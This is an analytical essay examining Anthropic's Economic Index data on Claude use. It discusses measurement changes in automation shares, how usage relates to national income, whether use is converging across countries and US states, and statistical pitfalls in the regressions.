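The figure for February 2026 is 35% of Claude.ai conversations, but Anthropic calculated it with the 2019 version of the occupational codes, having used the 2010 version before. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic writes that the category's share had fallen by 18% in Claude.ai since August and risen by 14% in the API. If these are relative changes, the share under the old codes would have been about 30% in Claude.ai and about 50% in the API. The new codes seem to have added around five points to the Claude.ai figure, making a decline look like a small recovery.

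Anthropic describes a move from augmentative use in chat to more automated workflows in the API. A programmer who used to refine a script over ten messages might now give Claude Code one instruction. This programmer delegates more than before, but the Claude.ai automation share doesn't rise, because the work is no longer in the sample. The share may even fall. For example, if 45 of 100 chat conversations are automation, and ten of those 45 are coding jobs that move to Claude Code, then 35 of the remaining 90 are automation and the share drops from 45% to 39%.

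The real effect was probably smaller. If coding's share of Claude.ai conversations fell by six percentage points between August and February, and the automation share was 20 points higher for coding conversations than for the rest, the loss of coding would have lowered the overall automation share by 1.2 points. The drop would have been larger if the programmers who left were the ones who delegated most. The Claude.ai series increasingly reflects only what people do when they choose to chat, so it could stay flat while people delegate far more of their work overall. Countries whose programmers switch at different speeds will also lose different amounts of coding from their chat data.

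AI autonomy ratings vary with the product. In Anthropic's June 2026 comparison of its products, AI autonomy was rated 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. That gap is about ten times the increase on Claude.ai between November and February, when average autonomy rose from 3.38 to 3.41. For scripts and code snippets the gap was 0.53 points, and Claude Code had the higher rating for 26 of the 31 kinds of output.

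Better models explain only some of this gap between the products. Opus, the most capable class, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. The products also seem to lead people to work differently. For example, the median blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code. But people who choose Claude Code for a blog post are probably unusual, so the comparison can't show what would happen if everybody switched.

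### The new sampling method in June 2026

Earlier editions used seven-day samples, which balanced weekdays and weekends but couldn't balance out holidays, exam periods or deadlines. In the June 2026 data, personal use made up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and the shift was biggest in high-income countries. On 14 April, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

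Continuous sampling with monthly totals should make later editions less sensitive to the choice of week. But comparisons with earlier editions are harder, because the longer tasks in Cowork may involve more delegation than chat does. Several of the June comparisons also treat Claude Code and the API as separate products, whereas the February API sample included Claude Code.

The survey in the June report uses another version of the automation share. Anthropic drew up to 20 sessions per respondent from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code and calculated a share for each person, so a light user counts as much as a heavy one. This version suits questions about individuals, such as whether heavy delegators worry more about their jobs, but it doesn't belong in the same series as the 44% for February.

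### How large must a gap between countries be?

Within one edition, the same model labels every country's conversations, so if it adds four percentage points to every country's automation share, the gaps between countries don't change. A less uniform change may also have little effect on the gaps. Suppose a new model relabels 7% of each country's augmentation conversations as automation, roughly enough to raise an automation share from 45% to 49%. A country at 40% would rise to about 44% and a country at 50% to about 53.5%, so the gap between them would shrink by less than a percentage point.

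The gap changes more if the two models' labels differ mainly on one kind of request. This could plausibly be short editing requests, which fall close to the line between directive use and task iteration. If such requests made up 3% of conversations in one country and 6% in another, relabeling them all would add three percentage points to the gap.

Differences in the user base could add a few more points. Newer users have an automation share eight points higher than experienced users, so a country where newcomers account for 70% of conversations would have a share about 2.5 points higher than one where they account for 40%. That difference would be real, but it would reflect when people signed up rather than a lasting national habit. School calendars might add another point. If all these effects ran in the same direction, they would add up to six or seven points.

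For two countries with tens of thousands of sampled conversations each, such as India and Brazil, a gap of more than about seven points is therefore hard to attribute to the shifts described here. A gap of two or three points is too small to interpret. At Anthropic's minimum of 200 conversations per country, chance alone can produce a gap of about ten points between two countries with the same true shares, so a gap would have to be closer to 15 points to mean much. These thresholds are rough and depend on the assumed sizes of the effects.

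Comparing one country across editions requires subtracting the worldwide share from the country's share in each edition. This removes the change common to all countries, including any uniform effect of a new classifier. For example, if a country's automation share fell from 50% to 46% between August and November 2025, that fall matched the worldwide change.

A pattern across a hundred or more countries can be informative even when most gaps between individual countries are too small to interpret, because chance errors largely cancel out. But if labeling errors vary with national income, they create a false pattern that would look more certain as more countries were added.

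## How strongly does AI use rise with national income?

Appel and colleagues found that 1% higher national income goes with about 0.7% higher use of Claude.ai. Anthropic found the same slope in November 2025 across more than 100 countries. The slope depends on how Anthropic measures use and which countries it leaves out.

### Calculating the AUI

The AUI is a country's share of Claude.ai conversations divided by its share of the working-age population. In August 2025 the United States had 21.6% of conversations and an AUI of 3.62, while India had 7.2% and an AUI of 0.27. Use per working-age adult was therefore about 13 times as high in the United States as in India.

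Dividing each country's share of conversations by its AUI gives the population share that Anthropic must have used, which is 6.0% for the United States and 26.7% for India. Their actual shares of the world's working-age population are lower, at about 4% for the United States and 18% or 19% for India. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic left out countries where it doesn't offer Claude. China alone has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so leaving out China and some smaller countries would produce a difference of about this size.

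Anthropic's summary describes the denominator as "the world's working population", which doesn't fit these figures. According to the Anthropic data documentation for the September release, the population counts come from the World Bank, with a supplement for Taiwan, and the index is use relative to population share. That description fits either denominator, so the arithmetic is better evidence of which one was used.

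An AUI of 1 seems to mean average use among countries where Claude is available. Including the whole world would make every country's score about 1.4 times as high but wouldn't change the ranking or the slope.

The AUI is also purely relative. If every country doubled its use, no score would change, and a country's score can fall even while its people use Claude more. The AUI counts conversations, whereas Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) estimates the share of working-age people who use AI.

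### Locating conversations and removing abuse

An outside provider matches internet addresses to countries for Anthropic, so a German on holiday in Spain counts toward Spanish use.

Virtual private networks (VPNs) are a bigger problem. Anthropic excludes traffic from VPNs that its provider recognizes, but some probably gets through. People in countries where Claude is unavailable have a reason to use a VPN, and any VPN traffic the provider misses would raise the score of the country where the VPN's server is. The filter also removes legitimate users who use a VPN for work or privacy, which lowers the scores of countries where that is common. The net effect on the slope is unknown.

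Abusive traffic, such as one operator running many accounts, can outweigh genuine use in the figures for a small place. If the population total is the one implied by the US and Indian scores, a country with an AUI of 1 contributes about 270 conversations per million working-age adults to a sample of a million conversations. The Seychelles has fewer than 100,000 working-age adults, so average use would give it about 25 conversations. It would need an AUI of about eight to reach Anthropic's minimum of 200, which is higher than any score Appel and colleagues reported. The minimum is meant to remove unreliable scores, but a country this small is likely to reach it only if something is wrong with its data.

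Anthropic left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of its November analyses because of abusive traffic. In August, Appel and colleagues had noticed possible coordinated abuse in Utah, which had the second-highest use per person after the District of Columbia. They kept Utah in the data because their checks suggested the abuse wasn't driving the results.

The minimum of 200 conversations also affects the slope. A country with an AUI of 1 needs about 740,000 working-age adults to reach that minimum, but a country with an AUI of 0.1 needs more than seven million. Large poor countries, such as Nigeria, reach it even with low use, while small poor countries tend to appear in the regression only if their use is unusually high for their income. This flattens the estimated slope, so the true figure across all countries where Claude is available may be somewhat above 0.7.

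### What an elasticity of 0.7 means

Appel and colleagues plotted both variables on logarithmic scales, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The straight line through the points has the form:

ln(AUI) = a + b × ln(GDP per working-age adult) + error

The slope *b* is the income elasticity of use, the percentage difference in use that goes with a 1% difference in income. When *b* is 0.7, a country with twice the income of another has about 1.6 times the use per person (2^0.7 ≈ 1.62), and a country with ten times the income has about five times the use.

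The gap between the United States and India is fairly typical. US output per working-age adult is about 33 times India's at market exchange rates, so the line predicts about 12 times as much AI use. The actual ratio was 13.

An elasticity below 1 means that use rises more slowly than income. A country twice as rich as another has 1.6 times the use per person but only about 0.8 times the use per dollar of GDP. Poorer countries therefore tend to use slightly more Claude per dollar of GDP than rich ones.

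Anthropic's documentation lists 2024 GDP in current US dollars. Adjusting it for purchasing power would probably raise the elasticity. Suppose one country uses AI five times as much per person as another, and its income is ten times as high at market exchange rates but only five times as high after the adjustment. The elasticity between the two countries is 0.7 with the unadjusted figures and 1.0 with the adjusted ones.

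These results don't show that higher income causes people to use Claude more. Appel and colleagues suggest that other factors may contribute, including internet access, the share of people in office jobs, regulation, trust in AI and awareness of Claude. Only some of these vary with income. South Korea, for example, has a lower GDP per capita than Germany, but its AUI was 3.73 in August 2025, compared with 1.84 for Germany.

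### Income matters less clearly within the United States

Among US states, Appel and colleagues found an elasticity of 1.8, so a state that is 10% richer than another has, on average, about 19% more use per person. But income explained less than half of the variation in use between states. This share, called R², measures how closely the states follow the trend line, and it can be low even when use rises steeply with income.

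R² is low partly because the states' incomes per person are fairly similar. Most are within a factor of two of each other, whereas income per person in the United States is more than thirty times that in India. When incomes vary little, other factors account for more of the variation in use.

The kind of work people do seems to be one of the most important of these differences. Using the November data, Anthropic found that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation in AUI between states. A 1% larger share went with 0.36% more use per person, so a state with twice the share of these workers would be expected to have about 28% more use per person.

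This is partly expected, since about a third of Claude.ai conversations concerned coding. But Anthropic also compared each state's whole mix of occupations with the mix of tasks people bring to Claude, and use was generally higher where the two were more alike. For example, use was higher in states with more arts and media workers and lower in states with more transportation workers. If the same is true between countries, part of the 0.7 elasticity may come from the kinds of jobs that rich countries have.

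The gaps within the United States are also large by international standards. Anthropic calculates state scores relative to the US average, so multiplying them by the country's AUI of 3.62 puts them on the international scale. The District of Columbia's 3.82 becomes 13.8, about twice the score of Israel, the highest-scoring country. The lowest state's 0.21 becomes 0.76, below the average for countries where Claude is available. Commuters exaggerate the District's lead because their conversations at work count there, while the population figure includes only residents.

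### Does one line fit all countries?

Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that uneven use worldwide "remains well-explained by GDP per capita". Strauss (2026) disputed this in *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, a post on the research-blog archive Rogue Scholar. Strauss divided the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each. The relationship was weaker within each group than across all countries together. It was weakest among middle-income countries, where the slope was 0.44 and income explained about 17% of the variation in use. Strauss concluded that a single line hides important differences between countries.

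Strauss's code repository, *anthropic-econ-critique*, includes standard errors that can be used to test this conclusion. The last column of the table shows the range of slopes reasonably consistent with each estimate.

| Income group | Sample | Countries | Slope | Standard error | R² | 95% range for the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (without the Seychelles) | November 2025 | 37 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 17% | 0.12 to 0.76 |
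| High | August 2025 | 38 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 21% | 0.22 to 1.04 |
| High | November 2025 | 39 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 33% | 0.35 to 0.99 |

The low R² is weak evidence against a single line, because dividing the countries by income lowers R² even if one line fits them all. R² compares the variation that comes from income with the total:

R² = b²V ÷ (b²V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of log income and σ² is the variance of the errors. Suppose income explains 70% of the variation in AI use across all countries, and log incomes are evenly spread. If we split the countries into thirds by income, each group covers a third of the range of log income, so V within each group is one ninth as large. The slope and σ² stay the same, but R² drops from 70% to about 21%.

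If incomes instead follow a bell curve, the middle third spans an even narrower range, and R² would be about 12% in the middle group and 40% in each of the other two. A single line could easily produce Strauss's 17% for middle-income countries and 33% for high-income ones. The 70% is an assumption, but it fits Anthropic's statement that income "largely" accounts for the variation.

The difference in slopes would be better evidence, because splitting the sample by income shouldn't by itself change the slope. But the range for middle-income countries includes 0.7. The gap between the middle- and high-income slopes in November is 0.23, about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Strauss notes that the middle-income slope was also 0.44 in August, but this is little extra evidence because most countries' positions change little in three months. The slope may be lower for middle-income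 countries, but a sample of 37 is too small to tell.

Strauss also writes that Anthropic should have excluded the Seychelles. Anthropic's report does exclude it, as a footnote in the geography chapter states. With the Seychelles included, Strauss's separate line for middle-income countries has an R² of only 7%, and its slope is no longer statistically significant.

The critique is more persuasive about predicting use in a single country. A government in a middle-income country would learn little about its citizens' use of Claude by comparing its GDP with that of similar countries. Strauss suggests that education, internet access, languages and regulation may matter more, or that people in some countries may prefer ChatGPT. Some rich countries are also large exceptions. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss's page presenting the analysis, finds that use in Israel is about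 three times the level predicted from its income, while use in the Gulf states is lower than predicted.

The same page also concludes that middle-income countries use AI more than their wealth would predict, and that education, infrastructure and policy can raise use now. A weak relationship between income and use within the group doesn't show either conclusion to be true. The blog post mentions that the countries' deviations from the line changed direction between data releases, and the regressions don't include education, infrastructure or policy.

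### Is the gap closing between US states?

Anthropic has estimated how quickly use is evening out among US states but hasn't published a similar estimate for countries. Its model assumes that every state is moving toward an AUI of 1, and that the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion every three months:

ln(AUI now) = β × ln(AUI three months earlier)

If β is 1, the gap does not close, and a smaller β means faster convergence. The half-life, the time it takes for half of the gap to close, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β) quarters. With a β of 0.99, which Anthropic takes as typical of important 20th-century technologies, the half-life is about 17 years. A state with an AUI of 2 would fall to 1.4 after 17 years and 1.1 after 50.

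Anthropic estimates β by regressing each state's log AUI in November 2025 on its log AUI in August. The table shows how long the gap between states would take to close under these estimates. In this model, no state's AUI ever reaches exactly 1, so "parity" means that most of the gap has closed.

| Estimate | β | Half of the gap closes in | 90% of the gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th-century benchmark | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |
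| Ordinary regression | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Instrumental variable, weighted by population | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Instrumental variable, unweighted | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |

Sampling noise makes the ordinary regression exaggerate convergence. Suppose a state's true AUI is 0.50 in both months, but the August sample happens to contain too few of its conversations and gives 0.45. The November figure will probably be closer to 0.50, so the state will seem to be catching up. States overestimated in August will seem to fall back. If chance accounted for 10% of the variation in August scores, the regression would give a β of 0.90 even with no convergence, and the formula would predict that 90% of the gap would close in five and a half years.

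Anthropic corrects for sampling noise in states' August scores with an instrumental variable, a measure that predicts the scores but is unrelated to the noise. The instrument is how closely each state's mix of occupations matches the mix of tasks people bring to Claude. The first step predicts August scores from this measure, and the second uses the predictions in place of the measured scores. A state's mix of occupations doesn't depend on which conversations Anthropic sampled, so the predicted scores exclude the noise.

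This gives slower convergence and less certainty. The unweighted estimate of 0.89 differs from 1 only at the 10% significance level, and the weighted estimate of 0.86 doesn't differ significantly even at that level. Anthropic combined the results to forecast convergence in two to five years, but said it could be much slower.

The correction also assumes that a state's mix of occupations affects how its use changes after August only through its starting level of use. That is doubtful because programmers have been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, whose traffic isn't in the state figures. States with many programmers would lose more chat conversations, which would look like convergence even if their total use of Claude kept growing. The effect was probably small in November, when coding's share of Claude.ai conversations had fallen by only two percentage points since August, but it may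 have been larger by February.

Inequality between states also fell, another sign of convergence. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every state has the same use per person and approaches 1 when a single state has nearly all of it, dropped from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November. Some of Utah's high August score may have come from coordinated abuse that had stopped by November, in which case part of the drop would not reflect a change in ordinary use.

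With data from February 2026, Anthropic raised its forecast of how long the gap in use between states will take to close to between five and nine years. The five states with the highest use per person still saw their share of population-adjusted use fall, from 30% in August to 24% in February. Anthropic adjusts each state's use for its working-age population, so five states would have about 10% if use were equal everywhere. The gap is probably narrowing, but the forecast roughly doubled with three more months of data, so it is weak evidence of when the gap will close.

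### Is the gap closing between countries?

Low-use countries show no sign yet of catching up. Anthropic found that the Gini coefficient for use across countries was essentially unchanged between August and November 2025 and had risen slightly by February. The top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use rose from 45% to 48%. If population-adjusted use were equal across 115 countries, any 20 of them would account for about 17%.

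This measure gives each country the same weight, so India counts no more than Singapore. It shows whether the typical low-use country is catching up with the leaders, but it is a poor guide to the typical person. A large rise in India's AUI could bring hundreds of millions of people closer to the average while hardly changing the top 20's share.

School holidays may explain part of the increase in the top 20 countries' share. Anthropic found in November that coursework made up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries, and many students were on break during the February sample. If coursework accounted for 30% of conversations in every country outside the top 20 and 15% in the top 20, and two fifths of it disappeared during the break, conversations would fall by 12% outside the top 20 and by 6% within it. The top 20's share would then rise from 45% to about 46.6%, roughly half of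 the observed increase. The actual effect was probably smaller, because school calendars differ and many countries outside the top 20 aren't poor.

Strauss argues that growth rates are a better test than the Gini, which can look stable over a few months while gaps between countries slowly widen. Between August and November 2025, use grew by 22% in the median low-income country, 14% in the median middle-income country and 26% in the median high-income country. If these rates continued for a year, use in the median high-income country would rise by about 14% relative to the median low-income country and almost 50% relative to the median middle-income one.

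One quarter is too short to support that projection, and Strauss calls the result "by no means conclusive". Each sample contained a million conversations, so these figures can't show how much total use grew. They only show changes in countries' relative positions, so gains in some countries must be offset by losses in others. For a country close to the minimum of 200 conversations, chance alone could change the measured growth rate by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Taking the median reduces this noise, but the four-point gap between low- and high-income countries is still too small to be evidence of divergence. The slower growth in middle-income countries is more interesting and would be worth checking with the later data.

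Large swings in the leading countries' scores also affect any measure based on those countries. The table compares the August figures from Appel and colleagues with November figures from *Claude AI Usage by Country*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community that lists scores from Anthropic's data.

| Country | AUI, August 2025 | AUI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 7.00 | 4.90 |
| Singapore | 4.57 | 4.19 |
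| Australia | 4.10 | 3.27 |
| South Korea | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| United States | 3.62 | 3.69 |
| Canada | 2.91 | 3.15 |
| United Kingdom | 2.67 | 2.59 |
| France | 1.94 | 2.66 |

Israel's score fell by 30% in three months and France's rose by 37%. Sampling error can't explain changes this large. Israel's August score implies more than 10,000 sampled conversations, enough to keep the margin of error at around 2%. Israelis may have used Claude less relative to everyone else, but changes in abusive traffic or in the detection of VPNs could also have moved the score.

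By mid-2026 Australia had moved into first place for Claude use per capita. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australians were using Claude more than six times as much as expected from the country's population, up from 3.27 times in November. Some of this rise may be real, but the June 2026 edition also counted Cowork sessions together with chats. If Australians took up Cowork faster than others did, their score would have risen even if they chatted no more than before. Anthropic could separate the two effects by recalculating the 2026 scores from chats alone.

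## Do people in low-use countries delegate more of their tasks to AI?

In August 2025, Claude.ai conversations from low-use countries were more likely to be classified as automation, even after Appel and colleagues adjusted for task mix. Their estimate implies that, with the same task mix, the automation share would be about ten percentage points higher in a country that uses Claude as little per person as India than in one that uses it as much as the United States.

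The gap is in the share of conversations that are automated, so people in a country with a higher share can still delegate fewer tasks each. Suppose the automation share is 45% in the United States and 55% in India. Use per working-age adult is about 13 times as high in the United States, so Americans would still delegate about 11 times as many tasks per person.

### The expected automation share

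People in different countries use Claude for different work, so the countries' raw automation shares are hard to compare. Coding made up more than half of Indian use in August, compared with about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues found that coding's share tends to fall as use per person rises, while the shares for education, science, office work and the arts tend to grow, though the pattern is noisy. Requests for help with mobile apps were 1.85 times as common in Vietnam as worldwide, and requests about cooking and nutrition were 1.43 times as common in the United States.

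Suppose people everywhere delegate the task in 55% of coding conversations and 40% of other conversations. The automation share would be 47.5% in a country where coding is half of all use and 45% in one where coding is a third, even though people in both countries delegate each kind of task at the same rate.

Appel and colleagues therefore calculate an expected automation share, the share a country would have if each of its tasks were automated at the global rate:

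expected automation share = sum over all tasks of (task's share of the country's conversations × task's global automation rate)

The table works this out for an invented country with only two tasks.

| Task | Share of conversations | Global automation rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 55% | 33 points |
| Tutoring | 40% | 30% | 12 points |
| Total | 100% | | 45% |

If the country's actual automation share is 52%, it is seven percentage points above what its task mix predicts.

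The global rates include each country's own conversations, so countries with many conversations look slightly more typical than they are. India accounts for about a tenth of coding conversations. If Indians delegated coding ten percentage points more often than everyone else, they would raise the global rate by one point and appear only nine points above it. For the United States, with 21.6% of all conversations, a ten-point difference would shrink to about eight. Comparing each country with the combined rate for all other countries would fix this.

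### Adjusting both automation and use

Appel and colleagues use partial regression to check whether low-use countries have more automation than their task mix predicts. They run two regressions across countries, one predicting the actual automation share from the expected share and the other predicting the AUI from the expected share. They then fit a line through the two sets of residuals, the parts of each variable that the expected share doesn't predict.

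Suppose that countries with an expected share of 45% average an actual share of 48% and an AUI of 1.2. If the invented country has an AUI of 0.3, its residuals are +4 percentage points for automation and −0.9 for use. The automation residual is smaller than the seven-point excess because it is measured from the average actual share of countries with the same expected share, here 48%, rather than from 45%.

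The AUI also needs adjusting for task mix because the two are related. If the expected share accounted for 30% of the variation in the AUI, adjusting only the automation shares would make the slope 30% too small.

The slope between the residuals is exactly the coefficient *b* in a single multiple regression:

actual share = a + b × AUI + c × expected share + error

This equivalence is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. In either version, *b* is the difference in automation share associated with one extra unit of AUI among countries with the same expected share. The advantage of residuals is that the result can be plotted with one point per country.

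### How large is the difference?

Appel and colleagues estimate a slope of −3.112 (p < 0.001). The AUI accounts for about 39% of the variation in automation not explained by task mix (R² = 0.394).

Anthropic's data documentation gives the automation share as a percentage of the conversations that received a collaboration mode, and the AUI as a ratio. The automation share is therefore about 3.1 percentage points lower for each additional 1.0 of AUI. If the AUI rises by 1%, from 1 to 1.01, the predicted automation share falls by only 0.03 points, not by 3.1%.

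The next table applies the slope to pairs of countries, using their August scores and assuming both countries in a pair have the same expected share.

| Lower-use country | Higher-use country | Predicted gap in automation share |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (0.20) | Indonesia (0.36) | 0.5 points |
| India (0.27) | France (1.94) | 5.2 points |
| India (0.27) | United States (3.62) | 10.4 points |
| Nigeria (0.20) | Singapore (4.57) | 13.6 points |

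The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Fan and Nguyen (2026) count 114 countries with August task data in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper based on the same data. If the regression included all of them, the standard error would be about 0.37, and the slope would probably lie between 2.4 and 3.8 points per unit of AUI.

The line is much less informative about differences among low-use countries. The lowest-use tier runs from an AUI of 0.01 to 0.36, so the predicted automation shares within it differ by about one point at most. The highest tier runs from 1.84 to 7.00, and its predicted shares differ by up to 16 points. The slope therefore depends mainly on how high-use countries differ from the rest and from each other. Israel's AUI of 7.00 is so far above most countries' that it could strongly influence the estimate,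 which would be easy to check by repeating the regression without Israel.

Using the logarithm of the AUI would give more weight to differences among low-use countries, because a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 would count as much as one from 2 to 4. Appel and colleagues use logarithms when relating use to income, but don't mention using them in this regression. If they did, the predicted gap between the United States and India would be about eight points instead of ten.

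### Does income predict delegation?

The regression contains no measure of income, and the correlation between income and use isn't enough to show how delegation varies with income.

Suppose the correlation between income and use is 0.8 and the correlation between use and automation is −0.6. The correlation between income and automation could then be anywhere from 0 to −0.96. It would be close to −0.96 if the countries that use Claude less than their income predicts had unusually low automation, and close to 0 if they had unusually high automation. The Gulf states are rich countries in this group, so they would be a useful test.

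Anthropic's August files include both GDP per working-age adult and the automation share, so anyone can estimate the direct relationship between them. Neither the September 2025 report nor the January 2026 report gives a slope for it. In January, Anthropic wrote that "higher income countries use AI more as an assistant and collaborator", but it supported this by noting that high-use countries tend to be rich. The claim is plausible, but the size of the difference between richer and poorer countries is unknown.

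A regression with both income and the AUI could show which better predicts delegation, but a correlation of 0.8 between them would make the standard errors about 1.7 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. With just over a hundred countries, the estimates might be too imprecise to show which is the better predictor.

### The November data and the contrast with US states

In Anthropic's November 2025 sample, countries with more use per person again had lower automation shares, and their users also gave Claude less autonomy.

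This makes it unlikely that the August result came from an unusual week. The result also held after Anthropic switched its classifier from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. But the two samples cover mostly the same countries and languages, so a labeling error that both models make in Hindi or Portuguese, for example, would appear in both. The January report supports the direction of the August finding but not its size, because it gives no coefficient for automation and doesn't mention an adjustment for task mix.

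Autonomy ratings are higher in low-use countries, though they should be lower if people there simply sent more closed requests, such as translations. Task differences could still explain the higher ratings. People in low-use countries also bring tasks that would take a person longer to do without AI, and Claude.ai users give Claude slightly more autonomy on more complex work.

Across US states, Anthropic found no significant relationship between use and either automation or autonomy. The company suggests that incomes and kinds of use may vary too little within the United States for a pattern to appear.

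Use varies between states from an AUI of 0.76 to about 13.8 on the international scale. If the slope for countries also applied to states, the automation share would be about 40 percentage points lower in the District of Columbia than in the lowest-use state. Even if the slope were per unit of the logarithm of AUI, the difference would be about nine points.

The smaller number of states doesn't fully explain why no relationship was found among them either. With 50 states, a correlation stronger than about 0.28 in either direction would normally be statistically significant. The August result for countries corresponds to a correlation of −0.63, and a relationship that strong would almost certainly have shown up among states. A weak correlation of around −0.2 could easily have gone undetected.

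Heavier use therefore doesn't seem to reduce delegation by itself, or at least not by as much as the slope across countries implies. The pattern across countries more likely comes from something that varies much more between countries than between states, such as language or income.

### What the task-mix adjustment misses

The adjustment works only if Anthropic knows what people in each country use Claude for. The privacy filter hides much of this information for smaller countries.

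Fan and Nguyen found that 29.4% of conversations in the February 2026 country-level data had no task label, compared with 2.7% in the worldwide sample. Most of the missing labels existed worldwide but had too few conversations within a single country. Their August counts imply that about 26% of conversations lacked a label when Appel and colleagues did their analysis. These averages give most weight to countries with many conversations, so the loss must be greater in many countries with few.

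Suppose a country has 300 sampled conversations. Coding accounts for 40% of them and falls into a few common tasks, while the other 60% are spread over a hundred tasks with one or two conversations each. Only the coding tasks pass the filter. If the global automation rate is 55% for coding and 35% for everything else, the country's expected automation share is 43% across all tasks but 55% across the tasks that pass the filter. An actual share of 48% would then appear to be seven points below the expected share when it is five points above it.

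Appel and colleagues don't explain how they treat the hidden conversations. If they left these conversations out without rescaling the rest, the expected share in this example would be only 22%, because 60% of the conversations would contribute nothing.

The problem is fairly common. In 20 of the 81 countries that Fan and Nguyen compared across three samples, all the conversations with a usable task label belonged to a single occupational group. But they used only nine groups, and one covers professionals as different as programmers and teachers, so a country with only one group can still have several visible tasks.

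Because the expected share contains errors, the regression removes only part of the effect of task mix. Some of the measured relationship between use and automation could therefore still come from differences in tasks, although coding alone is unlikely to explain it. If coding's share of use were 20 percentage points higher in India than in the United States, coding alone would produce a ten-point gap in automation only if its automation rate were about 50 points higher than that of other work.

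The task labels are also broad. As Anthropic noted in January, an O\*NET task about debugging could cover fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. If programmers in one country mostly send small fixes and those in another mostly send large redesigns, they may delegate at different rates even if both groups would handle the same request the same way. This would appear in the regression as a difference between countries in how people use AI.

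Narrower categories would separate such requests better, but the privacy filter would remove more of them, and the earlier validation suggests that Claude assigns narrower categories less reliably. Calculating the expected share with both narrower and broader categories would show how much the slope depends on this choice. Anthropic could also calculate each country's expected share internally, before the filter removes the rare tasks, and publish only that share.

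### Small countries and equal weights

Appel and colleagues say they weighted every country equally in a related chart of task mix, and they probably did the same in the delegation regression. India's roughly 72,000 sampled conversations would then count no more than another country's 200. Equal weights are reasonable for describing the typical country. Weighting by conversations would better describe the typical conversation, but it would give the United States more than a fifth of the total weight.

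Random noise in small countries probably didn't create the relationship. Automation shares are imprecise in countries near the 200-conversation minimum, but this scatters them around the line without changing its slope. The AUI is also uncertain, by about 14% of its value, which is small compared with its range from below 0.3 to 7.

The privacy filter can cause a less random error, because it presumably removes collaboration modes with fewer than 15 conversations in a country. Suppose a country has 200 conversations, half of them automation, including 14 feedback loops. If the filter removes the feedback loops, 86 of the remaining 186 conversations are automation, and the country's automation share falls from 50% to 46%. If it removes 14 validation conversations instead, the share rises to 54%. Validation is usually the rarest mode, so the error may more often raise the share in countries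 close to the minimum number of conversations. These include large countries with low use and small countries with high use, so the effect on the slope is unclear.

Abusive traffic is another possible source of error. In Utah, where Appel and colleagues suspected coordinated abuse, the share of directive conversations was much higher than average. Such traffic in a small high-use country would raise both use and automation, weakening the negative relationship between them, but in a low-use country it could strengthen that relationship. For example, if a country had an AUI of 0.1 and 200 genuine conversations with an automation share of 45%, adding 100 directive conversations from one operator would raise the automation share to 63% but the AUI only to 0.15.

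Repeating the regression with at least 1,000 conversations per country would reduce these problems. It would also drop many smaller countries, so a change in the slope could come from the better data or the different set of countries.

### Country averages and individual users

A relationship between country averages doesn't show that people who use Claude more delegate less. The opposite could be true within every country. In the invented figures below, heavy users' automation share is ten points higher than light users' in both countries.

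| Country | Heavy users | Light users | Heavy users' share of conversations | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-use | 60% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| High-use | 45% | 35% | 80% | 43% |

The high-use country still has the lower average, because both kinds of user delegate less there.

Anthropic's data contain a reversal of this sort. In November, task success was lower in countries whose users wrote more sophisticated prompts, but higher in US states whose users did so. The relationship among states disappeared when Anthropic controlled for other characteristics. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks.

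A few programmers who send hundreds of directive requests can also raise a low-use country's automation share, even if most users there prefer to work with Claude step by step. Anthropic could check this by calculating each account's automation share and publishing the median for each country, with separate figures for light and heavy users.

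## Why might low-use countries delegate more?

Appel and colleagues called it "somewhat counter-intuitive" that countries with more Claude use per person had lower automation shares even after the adjustment for task mix. They suggested that culture or economic conditions might be responsible, or that early adopters in every country might automate more. Later editions of the Index contain evidence on several possible causes, but none tests a cause directly against the country data.

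Most of the possible causes rise or fall with national income, so it would be hard to separate them with a regression across a hundred or so countries. Comparisons between groups of users within one country are more useful. Data from US states also help, because use per person varies widely between states but has no significant relationship with automation. This makes any cause that differs as much between states as between countries less likely.

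### Do early adopters automate more?

The early-adopter explanation holds only if the first people to take up AI delegate more of their tasks and make up a larger share of users in countries where few others have joined. Anthropic accepts the second condition, writing in March 2026 that early adopters "still dominate the user base" in poorer countries and that this may be why use there is sometimes more complex.

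The tenure figures in the same edition are evidence against the first part, since people who had signed up at least six months earlier delegated less. According to Business Data Solutions, task iteration made up 28.2% of these users' conversations, compared with 24.5% for newer users, and learning made up 24.7%, compared with 21.3%. The share of feedback loops was nearly the same in both groups.

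Experienced users were also about five percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude rated as successful. They might bring easier tasks, so Anthropic compared the two groups within the same O\*NET task and the same kind of request. The difference shrank to about three points, and was about four after also controlling for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

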